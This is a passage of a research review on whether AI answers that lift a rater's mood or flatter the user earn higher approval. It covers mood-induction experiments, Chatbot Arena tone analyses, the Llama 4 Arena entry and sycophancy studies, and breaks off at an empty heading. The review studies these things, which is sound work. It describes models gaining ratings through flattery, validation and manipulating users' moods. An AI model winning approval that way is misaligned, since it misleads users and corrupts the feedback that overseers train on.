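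The design could have understated the effect of mood, because a mood from a short text may fade over 25 photographs and about 13 minutes. But the contrast between the texts was extreme. Few chatbot users have just read about an execution, and a cheerful answer is judged against a plain one rather than a horrifying one. If the funny text accounted for half of the gap, the gain over a neutral mood would be about 0.12, and it could be less given the earlier sign that bad moods matter more than good ones.

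The direction of the effect varies between experiments. In research that Västfjäll and colleagues review, people enjoyed funny film clips more after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. A study that mixed items like these with items that people rate higher in a good mood could find an average effect near zero even if mood affected nearly every rating. The average effect can therefore be much smaller than the effect on individual ratings. This matters less for training on approval, because a developer who collects ratings over many topics also ends up with something like an average.

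Few of these experiments involve choosing between two things. *Incidental affect influences choice preference among competing alternatives* (Kochanowska, Reutskaja and Wormwood, 2024) found that unrelated feelings can influence which option people prefer. The study adapted a task that usually shows a pleasant or unpleasant picture briefly, just before the thing to be judged. A feeling produced this way can become attached to one option, but a mood that a rater brings to both AI answers may not, so its effect on a side-by-side comparison could be close to zero.

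### People who rate for a record

Students evaluating their courses have slightly more reason to care about their ratings than laboratory participants, who have little, and two groups of researchers have tried to influence students' evaluations with sweets. In *Fudging the Numbers* (2007), Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee had an outside experimenter offer chocolate to three of six discussion groups just before they evaluated their course. The groups offered chocolate gave better evaluations. Michael Hessler and colleagues (2018) provided chocolate cookies to ten of twenty groups of medical students during an emergency medicine class. The students with cookies rated the teachers and the course material higher, by roughly half to two thirds of a standard deviation.

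The cookie effect is much bigger than any found in the large mood studies, and mood is only one possible reason for it. The students may have been grateful, and cookies do make a class better. The teachers could also see who had cookies and may have taught those classes in a more relaxed way. Youmans and Jee avoided some of these problems by having an outsider hand out chocolate after the teaching was over. But they gave it out by group, so if one of the six groups had a better term than the others, that could account for much of the difference. Neither experiment shows that the sweets raised evaluations by raising moods.

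Researchers can use weather to study professional raters without giving them anything. *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good* (Simonsohn, 2007) analysed 682 university admissions decisions. Readers gave more weight to applicants' academic strengths on cloudy days and to their other qualities on sunny days. Changes in cloud cover could alter an applicant's predicted chance of admission by up to about 12 per cent on average. The same weather helped some applicants and hurt others, so sunshine didn't simply make readers more generous. The result is closer to the idea that gloomy people attend to detail than to shifting evaluators' moods to win approval. The sample was small and the study didn't measure readers' moods, so it needs replication.

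Leif Brandes and Yaniv Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, used much more data, matching twelve years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather where guests were when they wrote their reviews after the stay. Reviews written on rainy days were about 0.1 points lower. Hotel scores commonly have a standard deviation of about a point, so this would be a d of roughly 0.1. The text of the reviews was also less positive, which fits a worse mood. But people wrote 6.5 per cent more reviews when it rained, and those extra reviewers may have been harder to please. Someone with a mild complaint might only write a review when stuck indoors. Brandes and Dover's figure is still among the most relevant, because a guest reviewing a hotel online is in much the same position as a user with a thumbs-up button. It also points to a problem for AI ratings, as mood could affect which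 users leave a rating as well as the rating they give.

Mood appears to affect even judges, who have strong professional reasons to ignore their feelings. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied juvenile court decisions in an American state with a popular college football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it should have won, and the effect came mainly from judges who had studied at that university. This makes mood a more plausible explanation, because a coincidence or a change in the cases would have affected the other judges too. Unexpected wins had no effect. If people who rate AI answers react similarly, a model would gain more by not annoying them than by delighting them.

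However, upset losses are rare, and researchers looking for effects of irrelevant events on courts have many events to choose from. A related study found that American immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days, but the effect disappeared when Holger Spamann (2022) corrected errors in the data and extended the period to several decades.

The workers most like AI annotators are those who do small online tasks for pay. *In What Mood Are You Today?* (Mengdie Zhuang and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2019) compared these workers' moods with their performance on information-finding tasks. Mood was related to how engaged and rewarded workers felt, but not clearly to their performance. The tasks had correct answers, which left little room for taste. Nobody appears to have put annotators in different moods, checked that the moods took hold, and then had them rate AI answers.

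### The range that remains plausible

Without such an experiment, the size of the effect has to be estimated from the closest evidence. The useful estimates of d, comparing people in good and bad moods, are about 0.15 from the replications on life satisfaction, 0.25 from the photographs, and perhaps 0.1 from the hotel reviews, where moods probably differed only slightly. For a single overall rating of a fairly ordinary answer, a d between 0.1 and 0.25 seems most likely. Zero is possible, given the results for disgust and the null results in politics. An effect much above 0.3 is unlikely, because several of the larger experiments would probably have found it.

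The experiments compare cheerful raters with miserable ones, but a model's gain depends on how far its answer moves a rater from their existing mood and how much of that change reaches the rating. The second quantity can be estimated roughly. In Duer and colleagues' pilot study, the funny text improved mood by a d of 0.70 over the neutral text, and the difference in mood between the funny text and the one about executions was presumably larger. Ratings differed by 0.25 between the funny text and the one about executions, so at most about a third of the change in mood reached the ratings. If the replications on life satisfaction used mood inductions of average strength, only about a ninth did.

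These fractions could be too low. People who guess that an experimenter wants them to feel cheerful may exaggerate how cheerful they are. In that case, the real change in mood was smaller, and a larger share of it reached the ratings. The fractions still allow a rough estimate. When Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026) showed people film clips online to make them happier, the effect on happiness was d = 0.43, and many participants reported no increase at all. If between a ninth and a third of that effect carried over, the effect on ratings would be a d of roughly 0.05 to 0.15. A joke in an answer to an everyday question probably improves mood less than a film clip chosen by psychologists, so for most answers the effect is probably at the lower end of that range or below it.

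Even the smallest plausible effects could be visible in forms of approval that users rarely give. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers get a thumbs-up, that users' liking for answers follows a bell curve, and that users click only when their liking passes some threshold. A d of 0.05 would then raise the rate to about 5.5 per cent, and a d of 0.1 would raise it to about 6.1 per cent. The larger effect would mean about a fifth more thumbs-ups from a change in mood that few users would have noticed.

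## How text and interfaces change a reader's mood

All these estimates assume that an answer can change a rater's mood. Psychologists have been changing people's moods with text for more than fifty years, so there is good evidence of what text can do when it is meant to change a mood. Changing a reader's mood with a chatbot's answer is usually harder, because the reader, like the woman asking about wine on her jumper, wants information and hasn't been asked to feel anything.

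### Sentences, stories and memories

In 1968 Emmett Velten gave people a series of sentences about themselves and asked them to try to feel the mood each one suggested. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues quote some of them in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*. The cheerful set included "I really do feel good" and the gloomy set "I have too many bad things in my life", while a control group read facts such as "Utah is the Beehive State". People who read the cheerful sentences reported better moods, wrote faster and talked more during the tests.

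Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues asked 106 people to imagine that each of 80 sentences applied to them, and to rate on a nine-point scale how they felt while reading it. Plain facts averaged 5.7, cheerful sentences 6.8 and gloomy ones 3.2. Compared with plain facts, gloomy sentences lowered ratings more than twice as much as cheerful ones raised them.

Stories and films change people's moods by absorbing them in events, so the experimenter doesn't have to tell them how to feel. *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) compared 11 methods using 250 measured effects. Films and stories raised and lowered mood the most, especially when the experimenter also told people to get into the intended mood. Every other method was considerably weaker at producing good moods.

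People can also change their own mood by recalling an event vividly, which brings back some of the feelings that went with it, according to *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot could prompt this by asking a user about her last holiday. It doesn't always work, though. In one experiment reviewed in the paper, 124 young adults wrote about five happy memories linked to songs. Their good feelings rose only from 2.74 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, and their bad feelings fell slightly.

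The average effect of 1.32 in *The Manipulation of Affect* combines good and bad moods. Mageras and colleagues break it down into 1.59 for bad moods and 0.91 for good ones. Film clips and happy memories had effects above 0.9, while jokes and music without instructions to feel anything had effects below 0.5. Clark, in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, puts the share of people who don't respond to Velten's gloomy sentences at 30 to 50 per cent.

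These effect sizes can also make mood changes seem bigger than they are. If people's moods are similar to begin with, a small absolute change produces a large d. Even after an induction meant to make them gloomy, people are often still in a slightly good mood.

A short text read on a screen is the nearest thing to a chatbot's answer. *Plain Texts as an Online Mood-Induction Procedure* tested six such texts online against two control groups. The texts changed mood in the intended direction, and the gloomy ones again worked better.

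### Feeling better, or only reporting it

People who guess what an experimenter hopes to hear may exaggerate their mood, which psychologists call a demand effect. Sixty sentences about how wonderful life is make the guess easy. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) write in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* that reading about happiness may also bring happy ideas to mind without making the reader happy.

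Demand effects seem to explain only part of the change. Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects when researchers hid the study's purpose or otherwise controlled for demand. Effects on behaviour were also smaller than effects on self-reported mood, but they were still above zero. In the online test of short texts, people's ratings of the pleasantness of uncommon words appeared to track their mood, and it is harder for people to guess the expected answer when rating such words.

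The instruction to feel something may matter more than the words. In a second experiment by Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues, 445 people watched a video and then listened to music for a few minutes. During the music, some read Velten sentences while others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. The cheerful version raised cheerfulness by 1.35 standard deviations compared with a neutral one, but reading the sentences worked no detectably better than trying to enter the mood with closed eyes. People inclined to give socially approved answers reported more cheerfulness, though this couldn't account for the effect. A chatbot user has no experimenter telling her to feel a mood, so her mood should change much less.

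Some experiments leave out the instruction. Pillaud and Ric's 2022 meta-analysis, *The Impact of Minimal Exposure to Affective Information on Mood*, combined 22 studies in which 2,159 people saw a series of pleasant or unpleasant words, pictures or faces without having to evaluate them. In Pillaud and Ric's own experiments, 110 words or pictures each appeared for 33 milliseconds while people judged whether a shape was a square or a diamond. People could see the items in some studies, while in others the researchers masked them, usually by showing something else immediately afterwards, so that people didn't consciously notice them.

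People felt better after seeing pleasant items than unpleasant ones (d = 0.30). When the items were masked, people felt slightly better after the unpleasant ones (−0.11). Pillaud and Ric suggest that people mistook the unseen tone for their own mood and turned their attention to its opposite to keep their mood stable. People may instead dislike having something pleasant cut off. Both explanations are speculative. The result for visible items is the relevant one for AI because users can see the words in an answer. For words alone, the effect was 0.19, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.38. That figure compares pleasant words with unpleasant ones, so the gain from cheerful words over neutral ones is probably about half as large or less.

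### How long a mood lasts

Induced moods fade quickly. In an experiment with 401 students, sad moods from music or memories were gone within four minutes by most of the usual definitions. In *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media*, bad moods faded fast for about two minutes and then more slowly. In *Valence lasts longer than arousal*, Gomez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2009) found that moods lasted longer. People who had watched unpleasant film clips frowned more during a computer task than people who had watched pleasant ones, and still felt worse when it ended.

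A good mood may be especially hard to maintain. In *Duration of mood effects following a Japanese version of the mood induction* (Monno, Nawa and Yamagishi, 2024), students read 60 cheerful, gloomy or neutral sentences over at least twelve minutes while recalling events from their own lives and listening to music or other background sound. The 25 students in the cheerful group were only 3 points happier afterwards on a 100-point scale, which could be chance, although a longer questionnaire showed a moderate rise in high spirits. After then working on a planning puzzle, they were nearly 12 points less happy than at the start.

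Reading dull sentences made students in the neutral groups less happy, by 8 to 23 points depending on the sentences and the background sound. On this scale, most of the cheerful text's advantage over the neutral text came from preventing this drop in happiness. Reading flat answers all morning may affect an annotator similarly, and a lively answer might win her approval mainly by being less tedious.

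### The Facebook experiment

The largest experiment on text and mood, published in 2014, took place on Facebook. For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock hid some of friends' posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some users saw fewer cheerful posts, others saw fewer gloomy ones, and control groups had posts hidden at random.

Users who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer gloomy posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was a d of 0.02, which would take about 40,000 people in each group to detect reliably.

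Critics doubted that the experiment had measured mood. The researchers used software that counts words from lists, so it scores "not happy" as happy. Errors like that could hide a larger effect. But users might also have held back good news because their friends seemed gloomy, in which case the experiment changed what they wrote without changing their mood.

The experiment also caused an outcry because the users didn't know they were in it. Facebook treated their acceptance of its general data policy as consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of an opt-out.

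Chatbots could affect mood more than this tiny effect suggests. The researchers removed only some posts from feeds that were mostly about other people, whereas a chatbot replies directly to the reader about her own problem.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 Americans each hold three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4, on subjects drawn at random from a list ranging from gratitude to hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote in a journal for about a minute on each subject. After every conversation or journal entry, people rated their happiness at that moment from 0 to 100.

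For nine of the twelve subjects the groups shared, people were happier after chatting than after writing. The overall difference comes to a d of roughly 0.5, and it was largest for painful subjects. Heffner and colleagues' model, which adjusts for age, sex, education and symptoms of depression, predicts that an otherwise average woman would score about 70 after either writing or chatting about gratitude. After writing about hurt feelings, she would score about 42, compared with 60 after chatting about them.

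That is a big gap, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone happier than they had been before. The chatters were compared with writers who had probably just lowered their own mood by spending a minute writing about being hurt, so the chatbot may mostly have helped people recover from the question. Some of that recovery may also have come from the passage of time, because the writers gave their ratings after about a minute and the chatters after about five. If bad moods fade fastest in the first two minutes, the chatters would have felt better anyway.

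The chatters were also older than the writers (45 on average, compared with 37), and a smaller share of them were women (43 per cent, compared with 62). The paper doesn't describe random assignment. However, the difference in outcome remained after adjusting for age and sex, and the chatters' first messages, written before the chatbot had replied, matched the journal entries in length and tone, so the two groups probably began in much the same way. But people who have just spent five minutes with a sympathetic chatbot may feel they ought to report an improvement, and the similarity of the first messages doesn't rule that out.

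Heffner and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to put people's emotional well-being first. They didn't test a blunt or neutral version, so the improvement could have come from the chatbot's sympathy, its optimism or just people having something to reply to.

### Why the chatters felt better

Heffner and colleagues explain the result with what they call sentiment prediction errors. Earlier experiments had found that people's happiness during a decision task depends on whether their rewards are better or worse than they expected. The new model treats the emotional tone of a person's own messages as the reward:

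happiness ~ β₁ × sPE₁ + β₂ × sPE₂ + … + βₙ × sPEₙ

GPT-4 scored the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The prediction error (sPE) for the first message is its score minus 5, the neutral midpoint. For each later message, it is that message's score minus the first message's score. The β's are weights for how much each error matters. To treat long and short conversations alike, the researchers averaged the errors for the messages between the first and the last. The estimated weights were 2.20 for the first message, 0.55 for the middle ones (which could be due to chance) and 0.97 for the last.

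Suppose a man's first message about a quarrel scores 2, his middle messages average 4 and his last one scores 6. His errors are −3, +2 and +4. If the weights are in points of happiness per point of tone, the weighted errors add up to about −1.6 points of happiness. If he had written the same first message in a journal and stopped there, the total would be −6.6. In this model, the chat helps because he ends up writing more positively than he began.

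The researchers fitted the model only to the chats, but its predictions still correlated fairly well with the journal-writers' average happiness (r = 0.47). However, the researchers didn't ask people what tone they expected, so calling these numbers prediction errors is an interpretation. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that people start writing more cheerful messages because they already feel better.

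### Mirroring

The chatbot's tone followed the user's but was usually more positive. Averaged over a conversation, the relationship was roughly:

chatbot's tone = 3.9 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user whose messages rated 2 for positivity would therefore get replies rated about 5, while a user at 8 would get replies at about 8.6. The wider gap for the unhappy user fits the larger benefit on painful subjects.

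The chatbot and its users seemed to influence each other's tone, since each side's tone predicted that of the other's next message about equally well. On painful subjects, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in users' tone that the analysis could explain, compared with 46 per cent on pleasant ones. However, users' messages became slightly less positive during conversations on pleasant subjects, even though the chatbot stayed just as upbeat. Part of the improvement on painful subjects may be the same drift towards a neutral tone, as people finish describing an upsetting event, such as a quarrel, and move on to what they did next.

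Chatbots also mirror people's emotions in everyday use. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. It used a classifier to label the emotions in each message, and found that the chatbots followed users' emotions closely and tended to respond with affirmation. Some of the conversations turned to verbal abuse or self-harm. People probably post the chats they find funny, touching or shocking, so the sample isn't typical. The classifier also measured the tone of the messages rather than users' moods.

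Mirroring differs from sycophancy, because a reply can match a user's tone while disagreeing with everything the user says. It also isn't obviously a way to improve mood, since a chatbot that matched a user's misery would probably not make the user feel better. In Heffner and colleagues' data, the most useful replies seemed to be close enough to the user's mood to sound sympathetic, but a little more hopeful.

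When someone comes to talk about being hurt, a good conversation should help them feel better, among other things, and it deserves a high rating for doing so. Warmth becomes mood-shifting when it leads to a high rating for bad advice.

### Emoji, voice, colour and waiting

There is less evidence on how the interface affects mood. Many emoji are faces, and in Pillaud and Ric's meta-analysis, the difference in mood between seeing pleasant and unpleasant faces was only d = 0.05, compared with 0.52 for other visible pictures. Few studies used visible faces and the margin of error is very wide, so a moderate effect remains possible. People may also react differently to a smile they take as directed at them.

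Mood inductions often use colour, but researchers seldom test it separately. Monno and colleagues showed their cheerful sentences in orange on yellow and their gloomy ones in grey on blue, because people associate those colours with happy and sad music. The experiment combined the colours with the sentences and music, so it can't show how much the colours added, if anything.

The most relevant experiment on voice is a four-week trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported in 2025. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice. Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. This is only indirect evidence about ratings, because loneliness over a month is different from a mood that affects a single rating.

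Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more satisfied with a customer-service chatbot that paused briefly before replying than with one that replied almost instantly. They also thought the slower chatbot was more human. This is evidence about approval, and the pause may have raised satisfaction without changing anyone's mood.

Interface features matter less to what a model could learn, because the model usually doesn't control them. A company chooses the colours and the voice, and they are the same for good and bad answers. Emoji are the exception, since the model writes them itself.

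### One answer or a long conversation

Nobody seems to have measured how much one ordinary chatbot answer changes a reader's mood, so any figure is a guess based on these related experiments. Jokes produced a d below 0.5 among people taking part in a mood experiment, and the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words was 0.19. A friendly answer to a practical question might improve mood by 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations compared with a plain one. If between a ninth and a third of that improvement carried over to the rating, as estimated earlier, the rating would rise by less than 0.07 standard deviations. For many readers the change would be zero, because they skip the joke and look for the instructions.

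A longer conversation about something painful has more opportunity to change the reader's mood. If Heffner and colleagues' 0.5 is accurate, the same fractions give an effect on ratings of about 0.06 to 0.17. The true figure is probably lower, because the extra minutes gave the chatters a head start. But a conversation has a clear advantage over a single answer because every reply can renew the mood before it fades. *Inducing Sadness and Anxiousness through Visual Media* similarly recommends that experimenters play suitable music during the task to maintain a mood.

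Timing matters for single answers too. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after laughing rates the answer while her mood is strongest, whereas a paid annotator who spends ten minutes checking the answer's claims will have lost most of that mood before choosing a score.

The largest changes in mood from a short answer probably come from its content rather than its tone. A man who asks about a lump on his neck and reads that it is almost certainly harmless may feel better than any joke could make him. He has good reason to be pleased with the answer if it is right, but he will feel just as relieved when he rates it if it is wrong.

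## Whether pleasant and flattering answers get better ratings

Putting evaluators in a better mood can help a model in training only if the answers that do so also win more approval. Several large sets of ratings show how well people rate pleasant answers. Most of the researchers measured the answers' tone or how much they took people's side, and didn't ask how the raters felt.

### Tone and votes on Chatbot Arena

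Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its staff turn the votes into a popular ranking of models. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Connor Chen, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues examined whether voters favour emotionally expressive answers.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones. Very positive meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, neutral meant calm and factual, and very negative meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. Gemini was instructed to ignore what the user wrote and whether the subject was a happy one, so a kind answer about a funeral could count as positive. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of votes that answers with the row's tone won against answers with the column's tone.

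| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |

Very positive answers beat every other tone, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. Connor Chen and colleagues think the very negative answers did well because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and reward a model that plays along. If so, those users probably found the answers funny, even though Gemini had labelled them very negative.

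These percentages don't show that tone won the votes. The cheerful answers may have been longer, or may have come from better models. To allow for this, the team used a regression that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had developed for length and formatting. Arena normally gives each model a strength, β, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which model will win. The regression adds the differences in style between the two answers (z), each with its own weight (γ):

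P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts as a much bigger gap than 500 against 520. A positive γ means voters tend to favour the answer with more of the feature even when the two models are equally strong.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. The weights for tone were 0.029 for very positive, 0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, and the number of emoji had almost no weight. Between two evenly matched models, one extra unit of length would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent, and one extra unit of very positive tone would raise it to 50.7 per cent. The size of a unit depends on how the team scaled each feature, but a very positive answer's advantage over a neutral one is probably only a few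 percentage points, compared with 14 in the raw votes. Without length and formatting in the regression, the weight on very positive tone rose to 0.042, so some of the success of cheerful answers came from their length and layout.

The regression could also hide part of the effect. If a model is cheerful in every answer, the regression can't separate the effect of its cheerfulness on votes from the effect of its strength. Another problem, which the team admits, is that positive tone may go with better answers. A model that has found the bug in someone's code can sound pleased about it, while one that hasn't is more likely to apologise. Only an experiment that changed the tone and nothing else could rule this out.

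A good mood may help both answers in a comparison, so Arena's votes would mostly measure whether people like the cheerful answer itself.

### The Llama 4 entry

Controlling for length, formatting, tone and emoji together moved Claude 3.7 up the ranking and moved Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental down. Meta had customised Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental to please people.

Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, but it had entered a different version in Arena. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta disclosed in fine print that the entry was an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena changed its rules and added the public version to the ranking, where it placed below several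 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AI News reported.

Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests, so other researchers could see what Meta's customising had changed. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the public version and had another AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of various traits. They scored each trait from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that the Arena version showed more of it in every pair. Enthusiasm scored 0.95, so the Arena version was more enthusiastic almost every time.

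But the Arena version was also almost always longer (0.97) and used more bold and italic text (0.96). If the weights from Arena's regression apply here, the extra length probably won more votes than the enthusiasm did. The case shows that a company can customise a model for human approval and end up with a much more cheerful one. It is unclear how much the cheerfulness contributed to the votes, and nobody measured whether it improved voters' moods.

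### Newer analyses of tone

Findeis and colleagues also looked at which traits Arena voters favoured in general, using 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. The five most favoured were structured formatting, length, factual correctness, giving examples and sounding confident. Voters disliked an avoidant tone, but cheerfulness and friendliness did not rank near the top.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a larger set of 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. The set includes counts of length and formatting but no labels for tone. Liu (2026) computed a simple sycophancy score from the text of the answers and compared it with the results of about 98,000 of the votes. The score didn't help predict which answer won (p = 0.72), whereas word count was the best predictor. A score like this can detect stock compliments, but it would probably miss an answer that calmly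 endorses a bad plan.

The most careful analysis so far is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Zihan Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which uses PRISM, a public collection of ratings from late 2023. People from many countries typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated each from 1 to 100. The paper compared answers to the same prompt, using 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people, and adjusted for which model had written each answer. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. One that was a standard deviation more positive in its wording scored only 0.19 points higher, and one with more phrases such as "great question" or "I completely understand" scored 0.09 points higher. The standard errors for similar features were around 0.2 points, so the last two effects could be zero.

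On the same scale, 5.56 points is about 0.23 of a standard deviation, so the effect of positive wording is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. However, the models were old and may not have varied much in warmth. Connor Chen and colleagues began their analysis in 2025 because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The measure of positive wording also relies on counting words, so it doesn't separate a cheerful manner from a cheerful subject.

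Zihan Chen and colleagues also tested whether some people consistently reward a feature more than others do. They found such differences for length, but not for positive wording or validating phrases. Those two features would therefore have given a model little signal for learning to treat easily swayed raters differently. But with about six conversations per person, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

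Tone probably matters more in emotional conversations. *EmoStance* (2026) tests a system that chooses an emotional direction for its replies to people describing their feelings. People compared its replies with those of other systems 800 times, and preferred EmoStance's in 62 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. But the right tone is part of a good reply to someone in distress, so people could prefer these replies without feeling any better themselves.

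### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy has a clearer effect on ratings than tone does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reported three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The first two experiments used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. In all four, readers had decided against the person who posted. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the critical model had instructions to stay polite. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot over eight rounds of live chat.

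People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes and 0.46 in the live chats, where the effect size (d) was roughly a third. People were also about 13 per cent more willing to use the sycophantic model again. They became more convinced they had been in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the live chats.

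The first experiment also varied the style of the reply. Half of its 804 participants read a warm, human-like version and half a neutral, machine-like one, and each style came in a sycophantic and a critical form. Style had no statistically significant main effect on rated quality, but whose side the reply took made a clear difference, so people seem to have responded to its content more than its tone. If a friendly voice won approval by cheering people up, the warm replies should have got better ratings whether or not they endorsed the person.

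Tone may still affect ratings, for two reasons. First, the margin of error on the effect of sycophancy was about a third of a point in either direction, and the margin for style was probably similar. The experiment could therefore have missed a 0.2-point benefit from warmth, which is about the size of benefit we would expect from mood. Second, participants may have found the neutral style fairly friendly. In a separate experiment on how people check a chatbot's information, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated a deliberately neutral chatbot 4.78 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, and a warm one 5.66.

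The result also counts only against an effect of moods caused by tone. Content can change a mood too, and reading that you handled a quarrel badly is unpleasant however politely the chatbot puts it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect annoyance at the critical reply as much as pleasure in the flattering one. That would fit the earlier signs that bad moods lower judgments more reliably than good moods raise them.

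The effect on ratings was weaker when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined disputes. If hurt feelings explained the ratings, the effect would probably have been strongest for people's own conflicts. This is only a hint, because the experiments differed in other ways. For example, a model may soften its criticism over eight rounds of chat. Participants also often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and people who think an answer is objective have a reason to rate it highly whatever their mood.

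The second experiment showed that ratings can change even when a reply's wording stays the same. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed a person had written it rated its quality 0.64 points higher, the same difference that sycophancy made in the first experiment. People may trust human advice more, or may feel better for having received it. The main results of the three experiments don't include a measure of mood, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

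### Praise that people know is groundless

An older experiment did measure feelings. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them one of three kinds of feedback. One group received praise they believed was sincere. Another received praise they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, which the experimenters called flattery. The third received generic feedback.

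Compared with people who got generic feedback, people who were flattered reported feeling better and rated their own performance, the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

Fogg and Nass's flattery result is closer to mood-shifting than the disputes are, because people had no good reason to believe the praise. If they were only rewarding the computer for judging their work correctly, praise they knew to be empty should have had little effect. Yet they also rated their own performance more highly, so the praise may have changed their opinion of themselves anyway. Flattery raised both feelings and evaluations, as expected from mood-shifting, but the feelings could be a by-product of people thinking they had done well.

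The experiment also had only about 14 people in each group, so it probably overstates the effects, as the early experiments on mood and life satisfaction did.

In a companion experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people return a computer's favours. A computer first helped participants with a web search. They could then help a computer by comparing colours on its screen, supposedly to improve its palette. Among people whose search had gone very well, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved to an identical machine made 5.9.

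Both groups had received equally good help, so if it had simply put them in a generous mood, the second machine should have benefited as much as the first. People were apparently returning a favour to the computer that had helped them. The people who stayed also felt happier, but since the help was the same, that difference probably arose during the colour task and didn't cause their extra effort. Each group had only 19 people, and the experiment measured effort, not ratings, but it suggests that gratitude towards a particular model could be another reason for a high rating.

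### Enjoyment without facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on flattering chatbots. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with AI models, mostly about divisive political issues such as gun control and abortion. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others to one instructed to question them. A control group in the first experiment talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

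People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to use them. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested why. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the person's view, while others validated the person or disagreed without giving any facts. One-sided facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

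People can enjoy a chatbot's support even when it gives them no new reason to think they are right. This makes it less likely that people like sycophantic answers only for their supporting evidence. But someone can enjoy a conversation because it is agreeable without much change in mood, and saying they enjoyed it is already a kind of rating.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people who talked to sycophantic chatbots were more likely to see themselves as better than average in intelligence, empathy and other good qualities. A boost to self-esteem could therefore explain the enjoyment. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they may have approved of the sycophantic ones partly because they thought they were more accurate.

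### Measuring mood and ratings together

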